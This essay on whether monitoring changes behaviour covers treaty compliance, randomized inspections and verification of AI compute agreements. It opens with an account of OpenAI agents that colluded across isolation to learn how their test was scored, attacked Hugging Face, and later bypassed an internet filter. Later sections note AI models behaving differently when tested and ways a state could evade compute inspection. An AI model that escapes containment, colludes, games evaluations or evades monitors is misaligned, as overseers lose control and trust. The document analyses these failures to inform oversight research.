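OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack was much larger than Anthropic's response to either review, but it is harder to say how much of it outsiders prompted. The attack took place on 11–13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably carried it out. Three outside researchers then investigated.

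METR published the investigation on 26 August, according to *Featured Research*, its list of reviews. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had thought were isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how their test was scored. According to Mother Jones, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, later acknowledged that he lacked good methods for understanding what many agents were doing together.

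By the time those findings appeared, OpenAI had already taken its first big steps. The dates help to separate the causes.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Most likely prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI pauses parts of the work on its Astra model | Its own tests of the model's coding and hacking skills |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a pause in some training and an overhaul of its research and training systems | The attack |
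| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their findings | The attack |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its largest planned training run | Unclear |
| By 25 September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | Further incidents |
| 28 September | News breaks that OpenAI has shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Its own tests, in which the model exceeded its authorised scope |
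| Mid-November | California sues OpenAI | The attack and dozens of other incidents |
| 16 November | OpenAI names four outside assessors | Political pressure and the White House Accord |

X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) attributes the pause of 7 August to internal evaluations. The slowdown of 18 August followed the attack, which X-Risk Daily notes had caught officials unawares. Neither step can have been a response to the report published on 26 August. But the investigators had been working with OpenAI since late July and may have told its staff what they were finding. If so, they deserve credit for some of the overhaul, but neither side has said which parts.

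A pause in training prevents the agents from doing harm while it lasts, but it corrects the problem only if something has changed when training resumes. *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's account of that summer, says that the company kept its largest run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September, 23 days after the restart, an agent in a training run bypassed the filter meant to keep it off the internet and questioned an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributes the September pause to this incident, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer.

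The September escape repeated the general fault of a model in training reaching systems it was not supposed to reach. It was much less harmful than the July attack, and OpenAI stopped the run and disclosed the escape within five days. In July, Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. These events suggest OpenAI had become better at noticing escapes but not yet good enough at preventing them. The probing of government sites is weaker evidence that the fault recurred, because some of it may have happened before the August safeguards.

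OpenAI has promised not to resume such training until it is confident in additional safeguards. Outsiders will need a re-test to share that confidence. OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed to a second examination of the monitoring system that outside researchers found flaws in over the summer.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI would probably have been possible without the investigation that METR published in August. According to ITPro, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", and blamed a culture that put growth and speed before safety. METR's investigation concerned one of the 80, and OpenAI disclosed several of them itself, though METR may have given the state useful evidence. Bonta's claims are allegations that OpenAI can contest in court, and the number of incidents does not show how serious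 the typical one was.

The investigators most clearly affected what the public knows. Without them, the only detailed account of the agents' behaviour would have been OpenAI's. They may also have made it easier for OpenAI to accept the four assessors in November, since the company cited the investigation as part of its earlier work with outsiders. But OpenAI was already under pressure to do so from the Accord and Altman's September promise.

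### New York City and the European Commission

Public bodies can return to a finding years later, but private evaluators can do so only if the company lets them back in. In 2023 the New York State Comptroller reported that New York City's agencies had "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" to governing their own use of AI. The audit covered several agencies, including the police and education departments, from 2019 to 2022. It was separate from his later audit of how the city enforces its hiring-software law. His staff then followed up on the 2023 findings to see what had changed.

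Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* reports that by April 2026 the city had only partly implemented the recommendations. It had defined AI, issued preliminary guidance on generative AI, set up a steering committee and begun to assess the risks of some tools. It still had no complete inventory of the AI its agencies used, no consistent citywide standards, and no formal way for the public to raise concerns.

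The city had mostly finished the tasks that a central office can do by itself. An inventory is harder because it depends on agencies voluntarily reporting what they use. The missing inventory also undermines the other tasks, since nobody can assess the risks of a tool that is not on the list. The city replied that its annual report in March had documented a record number of algorithmic tools. Agencies may have been reporting more fully, or they may only have been using more AI.

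A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability may do better, because it is supposed to analyse the agencies' tools itself and create a process for complaints. The office was due by June, and over the summer City Hall said the work was moving ahead and the budget included six positions. The City Council required the office by law, so if it succeeds, the Comptroller's findings will be only part of the reason.

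The European Commission has stronger powers than the Comptroller but has had them for much less time. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and impose fines, and its AI Office can test a model or appoint independent experts to do so. The office can also require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. In principle, it could therefore ask for much of the kind of evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report, and it would have to keep trade secrets confidential.

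There is no clear public sign that the Commission has yet fined a developer or ordered changes to a model under these powers. This is weak evidence of inaction, because the Act lets the office begin with a private "structured dialogue", so a company could correct a fault without outsiders hearing about it. Models on the market before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission's record with online platforms suggests that visible penalties will take a while. It opened its first formal case under the Digital Services Act in December 2023, against the social network X, and fined the company €120 million two years later. At that pace, a case opened this autumn would end in late 2028, and the developer would probably have replaced the model several times by then.

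## Measuring whether monitoring changed conduct

In most of the cases so far, something else changed at about the same time as the monitoring. Iraq had lost a war, Gorbachev wanted Western goodwill, and OpenAI had just learned that its own agents had attacked another company. To measure the effect of monitoring, researchers have to compare what a party did with what it would have done without monitoring. They can't observe this "counterfactual", so they estimate it, usually from the conduct of similar parties that weren't monitored. The estimate goes wrong if the monitored and unmonitored parties differed from the start.

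### How a useless treaty can look effective

Suppose a treaty bans a weapon but does not change any state's conduct. Of 200 states, 100 have little interest in the weapon, and 95% of them would forgo it with or without the treaty. The other 100 are tempted, and only 40% of them would forgo it. The states with little interest give up almost nothing by joining, so 80 of them join, but only 20 of the tempted states do.

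| | Uninterested states | Tempted states | States that comply | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 80 | 20 | 76 + 8 = 84 | 84% |
| Non-members | 20 | 80 | 19 + 32 = 51 | 51% |

Members comply far more often, although the treaty does nothing. The gap between the groups always has two parts:

observed gap = effect of the treaty on its members + gap that would have existed anyway.

In this example the true effect is zero, so all 33 points belong to the second part. Comparing uninterested members with uninterested non-members, and tempted members with tempted non-members, would show this, but governments do not publish which kind they are.

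Comparing each state with its own past does not necessarily show whether a treaty changed the state's conduct. If states join just after electing a government that has lost interest in the weapon, their compliance will improve around the time they join, even if the treaty has no effect.

Selection can also make monitoring look useless or harmful. Safety inspectors often visit a factory because somebody has been hurt there, so inspected factories may have worse records than others. But an unusually bad year is usually followed by a better one, so a factory's record may improve after the visit even if the inspection had no effect.

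### What treaty members would have done anyway

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) illustrate their reply to the Chayeses with a story about school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether her district has done any harm by cutting rehearsals by 75%. She counts the mistakes at concerts there and in a district that has not cut them. The orchestras in both districts make equally few, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier music. Governments similarly choose which treaties to sign, and they tend to avoid those they expect to break.

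To allow for this, Downs and colleagues ask how "deep" a treaty is, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They review cases and do not estimate an average effect. The 1972 interim agreement on strategic arms froze the number of land-based long-range missile launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those it had started. SALT II let each side's stock of nuclear weapons grow by 50–70%. Perfect compliance with limits like these is weak evidence that satellites or consultations restrained either side.

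The INF Treaty and START required real cuts, so they seem to count against the argument. Downs and colleagues reply that Soviet politics were changing so much that the country's earlier plans are a poor guide to what it would have done without the treaties. This reply suits their argument, but it is also a good reason to be cautious about crediting inspectors with the cuts, because nobody knows how many missiles Gorbachev would have scrapped without a treaty.

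### Three estimates of one promise

The most instructive statistical dispute about treaties concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty, under which a country promises not to restrict payments for foreign trade and other current transactions. In 2000, the political scientist Beth Simmons estimated the effect of that promise. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) reanalysed her data, which cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (Simmons and Hopkins 2005) replied in the same issue of the journal.

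| Comparison | How much less often signatories restricted payments |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | 50 points (26% of yearly observations, against 76%) |
| Simmons's original model, adjusting for measured differences | Up to 27 points |
| von Stein's model, adjusting for unmeasured differences too | 13 points in the first year after a country lifts its restrictions, then almost nothing |
| Simmons and Hopkins, comparing matched countries | 18 points in the year of signing, 24 in the year after |

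Adjusting for measured differences, such as growth and trade balances, removes at least 23 of the original 50 points, and the dispute is about the rest. A government's enthusiasm for open markets, which no dataset records, might lead it both to sign the promise and to keep it. Von Stein therefore estimated the influence of such unmeasured causes from the behaviour of countries that the measured causes leave unexplained.

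She also found that among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%, beginning about four years before they signed. The IMF usually encouraged countries to sign only after they had removed most of their restrictions. She concluded that Article VIII mainly screens for countries that are ready to comply and does little to constrain them afterwards.

Simmons and Hopkins object that a treaty can both screen governments and constrain them. A promise that is hard to make attracts sincere governments, and may also keep them from breaking it when a crisis tempts them to. A government might also improve its policies because it intends to sign, in which case the treaty helped cause the earlier improvement. The IMF tended to wait for countries to reform before pressing them to sign, which fits von Stein's explanation better but doesn't rule out Simmons and Hopkins's.

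Their statistical objections are stronger. When they removed the adjustment for hidden causes from von Stein's model and changed nothing else, the estimated effect rose only from about 10 points to 14 for countries that had just had restrictions, and from 13 to 16 a year later. Most of the drop from 27 points therefore came from other choices, especially how the model handled the time since a country's last restrictions. They also showed that one of her variables predicted signing almost perfectly, which makes this kind of model unreliable.

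For their own estimate, they paired countries that had been similar for four years before one signed and the other did not. They found acceptable matches for 42 to 47 of the 66 signatories. The 24-point effect has a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 43 points, so signing may have had almost no effect or a very large one. Matching can also account only for factors that have been measured. They used openness to foreign capital and membership of the world trade system as signs of enthusiasm, which is sensible but may miss a good deal.

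The promise probably had some effect in the first year or two, though we can't tell how much from these data. Its effect may also depend on who is in power. Joseph Grieco, Christopher Gelpi and Warren later found that the effect varied with how far a country's government had since moved to the left or right.

None of these estimates isolates the effect of monitoring. The IMF also held annual consultations with countries that had not signed, so signing changed a government's commitments much more than the monitoring it faced.

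### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Studies of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) face the same difficulty with less data, because few states have tried to build a bomb and those that did kept it secret. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that six of 13 statistical studies associated the treaty with less proliferation. The other seven had mixed results or found no significant relationship.

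*Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, is the most careful attempt to measure the effect of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It estimates how likely each state was to ratify the treaty, then compares members with non-members that seemed about equally likely to join. The estimated chance that a state was pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members.

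That is nearly a sixfold difference, and their tests suggest that a hidden cause would have to be quite large to reverse it. But CSIS points out that a government that wants a bomb has good reason to hide the evidence a researcher would need to match it properly. A large hidden cause is therefore plausible, and the result is better evidence that the treaty helped than of how much it helped.

It also measures the treaty as a package. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* explains that members must accept IAEA safeguards. They also get help with civilian nuclear technology and risk becoming outcasts if they cheat. If membership restrained a government, any of these might be the reason. *The Effectiveness of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* (Sauerteig, 2019) treats commitment, verification and enforcement separately, but it relies on case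 studies, which can't quantify the effect of each. Comparing members that accept the Additional Protocol with members that don't would come closer to isolating the effect of verification, but states choose whether to accept it.

### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention seems to offer a simpler test. It has banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons since 1975, but has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union helped draft it, joined it, and then greatly expanded its secret programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant at Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, which Soviet officials blamed on bad meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence only in 1992.

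The Soviet government destroyed more than 1,800 missiles under the INF Treaty, with American inspectors present, while continuing its biological weapons programme. A change of leader therefore can't explain the difference, which makes this a better comparison than most.

This comparison is still far from proof that inspectors would have stopped the programme. Missiles are large and have few other uses, while a plant that makes vaccines can also grow anthrax. Negotiators left inspectors out of the convention partly because inspection would have been so difficult, so the treaty without inspectors also covers the weapons that are easiest to hide. Inspectors do not guarantee compliance either, as Syria's hidden munitions showed.

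Other members also complicate the comparison. As far as anyone knows, most have never had a biological weapons programme, even though nobody was checking. The United States had renounced its programme in 1969, before the convention existed, and the Soviet Union continued its programme despite the convention. The convention on its own therefore seems to have changed very little in either country.

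A before-and-after test of verification nearly became possible under the Biological Weapons Convention. In 1992 and 1993 government experts examined 21 ways to verify compliance, from satellite images to medical examinations, and concluded that some would help. Negotiators met for 24 sessions between 1995 and 2001 and produced a 210-page draft agreement that provided for visits to declared sites. The United States then rejected it, arguing among other things that it would not improve compliance. That claim remains untested because the agreement never took effect.

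### Sending inspectors by lottery

Drawing lots solves the selection problem because a factory's chance of being inspected no longer depends on how dangerous it is. If enough factories enter the draw, those that are inspected will on average resemble those that aren't, including in ways nobody has measured.

In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) studied 409 workplaces in dangerous industries that California's workplace safety agency had picked at random for inspection between 1996 and 2006. They paired each with a similar workplace that was eligible but not picked. After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.4% compared with the other group (the plausible range is about 2% to 16%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. Inspected firms were no more likely to shrink or close.

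The researchers counted injuries from workers' compensation claims. This was a good choice because a firm with an incomplete safety log might keep a fuller one after an inspection, which would make injuries appear to rise. Employers can discourage claims, but an injured worker has a strong reason to file one.

The experiment measures the effect of a complete inspection, including any advice, orders and fines, but not the effect of having an inspectorate, because the comparison firms knew that an inspector might visit them too. That threat may have prevented many injuries in both groups.

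Benjamin Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) reports an experiment on the threat of audits in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. Ordinarily, a village had about a 4% chance that government auditors would examine its project. Olken chose some villages by lottery and arranged for them to learn, before they started building, that an audit was certain. The auditors would present their results at a public meeting.

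Village accounts could not show whether audits reduced theft, since a thief would falsify them. So when the roads were finished, engineers dug samples out of them to see how much stone and sand they contained, and surveyors checked local prices and wages. The team also built short test roads to learn how much material is lost without theft. About 28% of the reported spending was missing in villages with the usual 4% chance of an audit, compared with about 19% in villages that were sure they would be audited.

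A 100% chance of an audit thus prevented about three-tenths of the losses. The deterrence condition helps explain why audits didn't prevent more. Auditors worked largely from paperwork and mostly found procedural faults, which seldom led to punishment, so *p* × *r* remained low. Some officials also found other ways to benefit. In audited villages, more of their relatives got paid work on the road.

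In another part of the experiment, Olken had organisers invite hundreds of villagers to the meetings at which officials accounted for the money. This had little effect on average. It reduced missing wages, which labourers notice, but not missing materials, since few people can tell how much stone is under a road by looking at it.

The Californian result shows that a visit changed what firms did afterwards, while the Indonesian one shows that officials stole less because they expected a visit. The Gujarat experiment shows that honest auditors can reduce pollution even if the number of audits stays the same. These experiments are much better evidence that monitoring can change conduct than any treaty study, though none found that it changed conduct completely.

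### Good behaviour on inspection day

All three experiments measured outcomes separately from the monitor's visit, because a party may behave well only while it is being watched. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) shows a way to detect this behavior in American cities.

Many of the official instruments that measure fine particles in the air run only one day in six, on dates the US Environmental Protection Agency publishes in advance. Satellites can estimate particles on the other days. Over six weeks, the instruments run once on each day of the week, and neither commuting nor the weather follows a six-day cycle. If nobody reacted to the schedule, the air should be equally clean on monitored and unmonitored days.

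The air was about 1.6% cleaner on monitored days, and the gap was larger when a city was at risk of breaking the legal limit. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings, which ask people to drive less, on monitored days. This suggests that local governments acted deliberately, though factories may have adjusted their schedules too.

Even a small gap of 1.6% can make official data misleading. Suppose pollution would be 100 every day without monitoring, and monitoring lowers it to 98.4 only on watched days, which are one day in six. The official data, taken only on watched days, would show an improvement of 1.6%. The true average over six days would be 99.7, an improvement of about 0.3%, so the official data would exaggerate the effect of monitoring sixfold.

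Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Outside researchers helped to expose this by measuring the exhaust while the cars were being driven. AI models can also behave differently when they detect a test.

Keeping the dates secret makes staging harder, but a second measurement the party doesn't know about is better because it also shows how much staging there is. At the quarry, the town could compare late blasts on days when the official is visibly at the gate with the ones the neighbour's microphone picks up on other days.

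### From factories and villages to states and AI companies

The size of the effects in these experiments is almost no guide to how much monitoring changes conduct in arms control. The experiments took place under governments that could enter a site and punish violations. A factory in California cannot expel its inspectors, and a Javanese village cannot withdraw from Indonesia, but a state can expel international inspectors or withdraw from a treaty. A state may also want a banned weapon more than a village official wants to steal a few sacks of cement.

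The staging probably does carry over, and more strongly, because an army can move a missile with one order, whereas a city had to persuade thousands of drivers to stay at home. Olken's finding that even certain detection has a limited effect when punishment is unlikely should also carry over, and it matches the history of Krasnoyarsk.

AI companies are legally much closer to the factory, since a government can inspect them, fine them and stop them from selling a product. But a guard rail on a dangerous machine may protect workers for years, while an AI company may replace an audited model within months, so an improvement is likely to last only if the audit changes how the company works.

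AI governance researchers also lack an outcome measure equivalent to the compensation claim. For the worst risks, the outcome is rare or happens inside the company, so researchers rely on what the company says about itself, as in the study of the 2023 White House commitments. A company's statements may leave out misconduct, just as village accounts may leave out theft.

The small number of leading developers is a further obstacle. Suppose a law covered five of them and a lottery chose two for audits in the first year. There are only ten possible pairs, so even if the audits had no effect, the two audited companies would improve more than all the others one time in ten by luck. That is twice the rate most researchers accept. An experiment on whole companies therefore cannot settle whether audits change conduct at the frontier. But hundreds or thousands of firms use AI to screen applicants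 or answer customers, so laws that require those firms to have audits can be tested properly.

### A study of an audit law

New York City made its law on hiring software enforceable for every covered employer at once, in July 2023, without first measuring how much the software discriminated. That left evaluators with no comparison group inside the city and no baseline. A legislature passing a similar law could avoid both problems at little expense by planning the study before the law takes effect.

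Suppose a state forbids companies to let their chatbots give customers dangerous advice about health or money, and requires a yearly audit. The law covers about 240 companies. The ban should apply to all of them from the first day, and only the audits should be phased in. Otherwise a study would measure the combined effect of the ban and the audits, as the NPT studies measure the effect of a whole treaty.

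A public lottery then divides the companies into three groups of 80, whose audits start in January 2028, 2029 and 2030. Legislators may dislike assigning duties to companies by lottery, but there are too few auditors to start with every company at once. Phasing in audits by company size, the usual method, would mean comparing large companies with small ones.

The outcome must come from outside the company. Each autumn, starting before the lottery, researchers with ordinary customer accounts would put 200 questions to every chatbot, worded as real customers would word them. Graders who don't know which group a company is in would count the dangerous answers. The law would have to permit this, since some companies' terms of use forbid it. The results might look like this:

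| Share of dangerous answers | Autumn 2027 | Autumn 2028 | Autumn 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits from 2028 | 10% | 7% | 5% |
| Audits from 2029 | 10% | 9% | 6% |
| Audits from 2030 | 10% | 9% | 8% |

In 2028 the first group improves by three points and the other two improve by one without audits, so the audits account for two points. In 2029 the second group improves by three points and the third, still waiting for audits, improves by one, which again gives an effect of two. Companies that are still improving because of their own audits can't show what would have happened without audits. The first group improves by two points in 2029, so comparing the second group with it would wrongly put the effect of audits at one point.

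With 240 companies, the study would be large enough to have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a two-point effect from the first year's comparison alone, if the yearly change varies between companies with a standard deviation of 5 points.

Companies that are waiting may improve early because they know an audit is coming, which would hide part of the effect. The researchers should also test perhaps 80 similar companies that the law will never cover, such as those that serve only neighbouring states. If the waiting companies improve faster than these, they are probably preparing for the audit.

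Shared suppliers are a more serious problem. If 100 of the chatbots run on the same developer's model, and the developer fixes it after one customer's audit, all 100 improve at once and the audits appear to do nothing. The state could assign all the customers of one supplier to the same group, but that would leave far fewer than 240 independent units, and the study might be too small. The state should find out who supplies whom before it designs the lottery.

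Finally, the researchers should compare their own results with the auditors'. If a chatbot gives dangerous answers to 2% of the auditors' questions but 9% of equally difficult questions from researchers posing as customers, only the 9% figure shows what customers get. The difference probably means that the company prepared for the audit or that the model detected it.

Something similar could work inside a single frontier developer. If it runs 200 internal projects a year, an embedded evaluator could draw 100 of them for close review and tell those teams in advance. Afterwards, the evaluator would search the network logs of all 200 for models that had reached systems they were not supposed to. This would show whether expecting a review makes a team more careful, but not whether the company as a whole had become safer, because a manager who knew the draw could move the riskiest work to a team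 not due for review.

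## Verifying an agreement between states on AI

The United States and China have no agreement that limits how they train AI models, so nobody can measure whether monitoring one would work. Taking a hypothetical agreement through the same steps, from its wording to the response to a breach, can still show where it would be weak. Suppose the two governments agree that nobody on their territory will carry out a training run of more than 10²⁷ computing operations without 60 days' notice and agreed safeguards.

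### What would count as a breach

The number of chips needed for a large training run is easy to estimate. NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip, does roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. A run of 10²⁷ operations therefore takes about 29 million chip-days, or 290,000 chips for 100 days or 80,000 for a year. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, 290,000 chips draw about 400 megawatts.

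"Training run" is harder to define. A developer could stop at 9 × 10²⁶ operations, call the result a finished model, and start a "new" run from it. The agreement would have to count all the computation used to train a model, including the computation used to train any earlier model it was built from.

The term "agreed safeguards" is even less precise. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, point out that proving a model stayed under a limit on the number of operations doesn't prove that the limit addresses the danger. The two governments would need to list the safeguards, such as particular tests before release, and say who decides whether a developer has passed.

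### What inspectors could observe

| What inspectors observe | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and their supply chain | How many chips exist and who has them | Chips sold before anyone tracked them |
| Buildings and power | Large construction projects and heavy electricity use | Whether a building holds AI chips; work spread over many small sites |
| Network traffic | Whether thousands of chips are working together | The content, if it is encrypted |
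| Records of computing work | What the developer says each chip did | Work the developer left out |
| Staff | Plans, and tricks that defeat the instruments | A small, loyal team under close watch |

Baker and colleagues would base verification on chips rather than on electricity, which has many other uses, or algorithms, which take up hardly any space. Scher and Thiergart (2024) agree in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could track new chips from the factory. Scher and Thiergart doubt that anyone can reliably find secret data centres, though it may be feasible for sites with more than 50,000 chips. A state trying to hide 80,000 chips could split them among 20 sites, if it could get the sites to train one model together over long distances.

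Inspectors would need to establish four things:

1. Developers describe their declared computing work truthfully.
2. That work complies with the agreement.
3. The known data centres do no other large-scale work.
4. Nobody has a large hidden collection of chips.

A state that cheats has to get past only one of these checks and will choose the weakest. If inspectors would catch 95% of cheating at known sites but 20% at hidden ones, a careful cheater would have about a 20% chance of being caught.

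### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues describe six "layers", each a set of methods that could in principle cover all four points by itself. Using several layers would protect against the failure of any one.

**Security features inside the chip** would reveal the most. Secure boot, which lets a chip run only approved system software, could make each chip sign a certificate of the code and data it used. Confidential Computing could let an inspector test a model without seeing its weights, and the UK's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic. But these features would have to withstand attack by a government that holds the chips, and their record is poor. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Manufacturers usually can't fix a hardware flaw in a finished chip, and replacing 4 million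 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

**Network taps** are separate devices that copy a random sample of the data passing between chips, so that inspectors can compare it with the declared work. Both governments could examine the taps' design. Inspectors could see all the traffic only if manufacturers redesigned hardware next to the chips and the developer shared its encryption keys.

**Analogue sensors** would measure things like power use, and inspectors would check whether the declared work accounts for it. Like plutonium accounting, this method is vulnerable to measurement error. If a country declares 2 million chips, which provide 730 million chip-days a year, a 10% error is 73 million chip-days, enough for two forbidden runs. Discrepancies also arise when developers are honest. Scher and Thiergart note that chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run that needs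 10²⁵ operations on paper may take 1.5 × 10²⁵ in practice, which would leave a third of the work looking unexplained.

**Whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence** are the other three layers. They need little new technology, and a large training project involves many people who could report a violation. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. Even one insider can make a difference, as when Iraq corrected its declarations within days of Hussein Kamel's defection. But a government can choose loyal staff and watch them, and it will need fewer people as AI does more of the work. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors meet employees regularly in person, so that a government can't easily stop a worried employee from talking.

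Baker and colleagues conclude that states could start using the three human layers with relatively little preparation, but that cheats could probably get round the three technical ones until research advances. They don't say how long that would take. Scher and Thiergart do give rough estimates, made in November 2024:

| Mechanism | What it would help to show | Estimated development time |
|---|---|---|
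| Register of chips, with counts on site | Declared chips are where their owners say | Under 1 year |
| Register of training records | What each run consisted of | Under 1 year |
| Limits on data links between groups of chips | The groups can't join in one large run | Under 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of data-centre gates | Nobody removes chips | Under 2 years |
| Comparing power and network use with that of approved work | The chips are still doing approved work | Under 2 years |
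| Locating chips by timing their replies to signals | Chips haven't moved | 2–4 years |
| Re-running samples of declared training | The training records are true | 1–5 years |
| Tamper-proof processors beside AI chips | The chips do only permitted work | 2–5 years |

These are estimates of the work required, not forecasts, and they assume that governments want the result. The gate monitoring is modelled on START, the treaty under which American inspectors stayed at Votkinsk.

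Limiting data links is the most interesting of the quick options because inspectors would not need to see any code. When thousands of chips train one model, they constantly exchange large updates. A group of about 128 chips can run a model that answers users' questions by itself, and it needs to send out only text. If the operator restricts each group's outside connection to roughly what text requires, the groups can't efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors could check the cables and leave cameras behind.

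But the restriction would also hamper permitted work with images and video, and engineers are finding ways to train with less communication. It would be less effective at limiting reinforcement learning, because much of that training consists of the model producing answers, which small groups of chips can do.

### Checking training records against chips

Much of this work builds on Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a language model. In outline, the proposal works like this:

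1. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights in the chip's memory, in a form that an inspector can later retrieve.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate copies of the model.
3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips and check that each snapshot matches a point in some declared transcript.
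4. They test the transcript by re-running short, randomly chosen stretches of the training and comparing the results.
5. Governments track chips from the factory, so that nobody can train on chips that inspectors don't know about.

Snapshots of the weights on a developer's chips provide a check on its records. To hide a training run, the developer must keep the run's weights out of every snapshot as well as omit the run from its records. If it invents a training transcript instead, the invented steps must reproduce the weights on the chips. Researchers have found ways to fake such transcripts, and further tests that catch some of the fakes.

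Current law provides little of what the scheme needs, since the main European and American rules don't specifically require companies to keep training transcripts. Re-running the training also requires computers that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". The inspectors want to be sure of the result, and the developer wants to be sure that nobody copies the model.

Later designs try to avoid these problems. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes using network taps and repeated computation so that neither side has to trust any of the digital parts. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a way for an operator to prove that a declared group of chips ran nothing undeclared, but it does not cover whether the declared work was allowed.

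*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building thousands of small security blocks into each chip, which would stop it working without up-to-date authorisation. An attacker would have to disable every block without damaging the chip. Ten thousand blocks would need fewer than 400 million transistors, about half a percent of the number in an H100. This would enforce the agreement as well as verify it, but few governments would want a rival to share control of the switch. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

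Most of this remains design work. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that many of the technologies had yet to be built or stress-tested.

### How many chips to check

Suppose a site has 100,000 chips and its operator misuses 1% of them. If checks always detect misuse, the usual sampling formula shows that about 300 random checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one misused chip. Checking 300 chips is a small job for a site of that size.

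For this agreement, though, detecting the misuse of 1% of one site's chips matters little, because a thousand chips would need nearly 80 years to complete a forbidden run. Inspectors would need to sample chip-days (one chip running for one day) across the whole country. With 2 million declared chips, a run completed within a year would use about 4% of all chip-days, so about 75 checks of random chips on random days would give the same 95% chance of detecting it. The threshold makes inspection easier because nobody can train a large model on one chip, whereas an operator can divert enough plutonium for a bomb by opening one cask.

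To check a random day in the past, inspectors need a reliable record of what the chips were doing then, which Shavit's snapshots are meant to provide. Without the snapshots, inspectors see only what the chips are doing during the visit, and an operator who knows about the visit in advance can pause the forbidden run.

Checking declared chips does not reveal undeclared sites. If a state hid 80,000 chips in a disused mine, inspectors could check every chip on the declared list without finding the hidden ones.

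The best way to find hidden chips is probably to compare the number manufactured with the number declared. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that NVIDIA would ship 1.5–2 million H100s in 2024. Eighty thousand chips is about 4–5% of that, so the count would have to be accurate to within a few per cent, even though chips break, change hands and are smuggled across borders. That accuracy should be possible for new chips. For the millions sold earlier, inspectors would have to start from what the owners declare.

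### How far chips resemble nuclear material

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that chips are in some respects easier to control than nuclear material. Each item that nuclear exporters control because of its possible military use has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. Inspectors can also count chips exactly, which they can't do with plutonium because some always sticks to the pipes.

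The comparison between chips and plutonium is weaker once the chips are in use. A state that diverts plutonium has to move it past seals and cameras, but a state can misuse a chip without moving it. The same data centre may run a model for customers in the morning and train a forbidden one in the afternoon, using similar arithmetic. Locating every chip would therefore verify much less than locating all the plutonium.

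A trained model is also harder to recover than stolen plutonium, because a developer can copy it onto a few drives and hide them. Punishing the developer or destroying its chips wouldn't remove the copies, so corrective action may be impossible once the training run has finished. Inspectors therefore need to detect a run before it ends. If a run takes 100 days, a yearly inspection could easily come too late, while monthly checks would give governments a chance to stop it. Scher and Thiergart suggest guarding data centres so closely that the model's weights can't leave, but this would help only at known sites.

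The threshold would also become outdated. The amount of plutonium in a bomb has changed little since 1945, but developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If the computation needed halved every year, a model that once took 290,000 chips for 100 days would three years later take 36,000 chips for the same time, or 18,000 if chips had also become twice as fast. The governments could lower the threshold, but then inspectors would have to watch many more sites, and every count would have to be more accurate.

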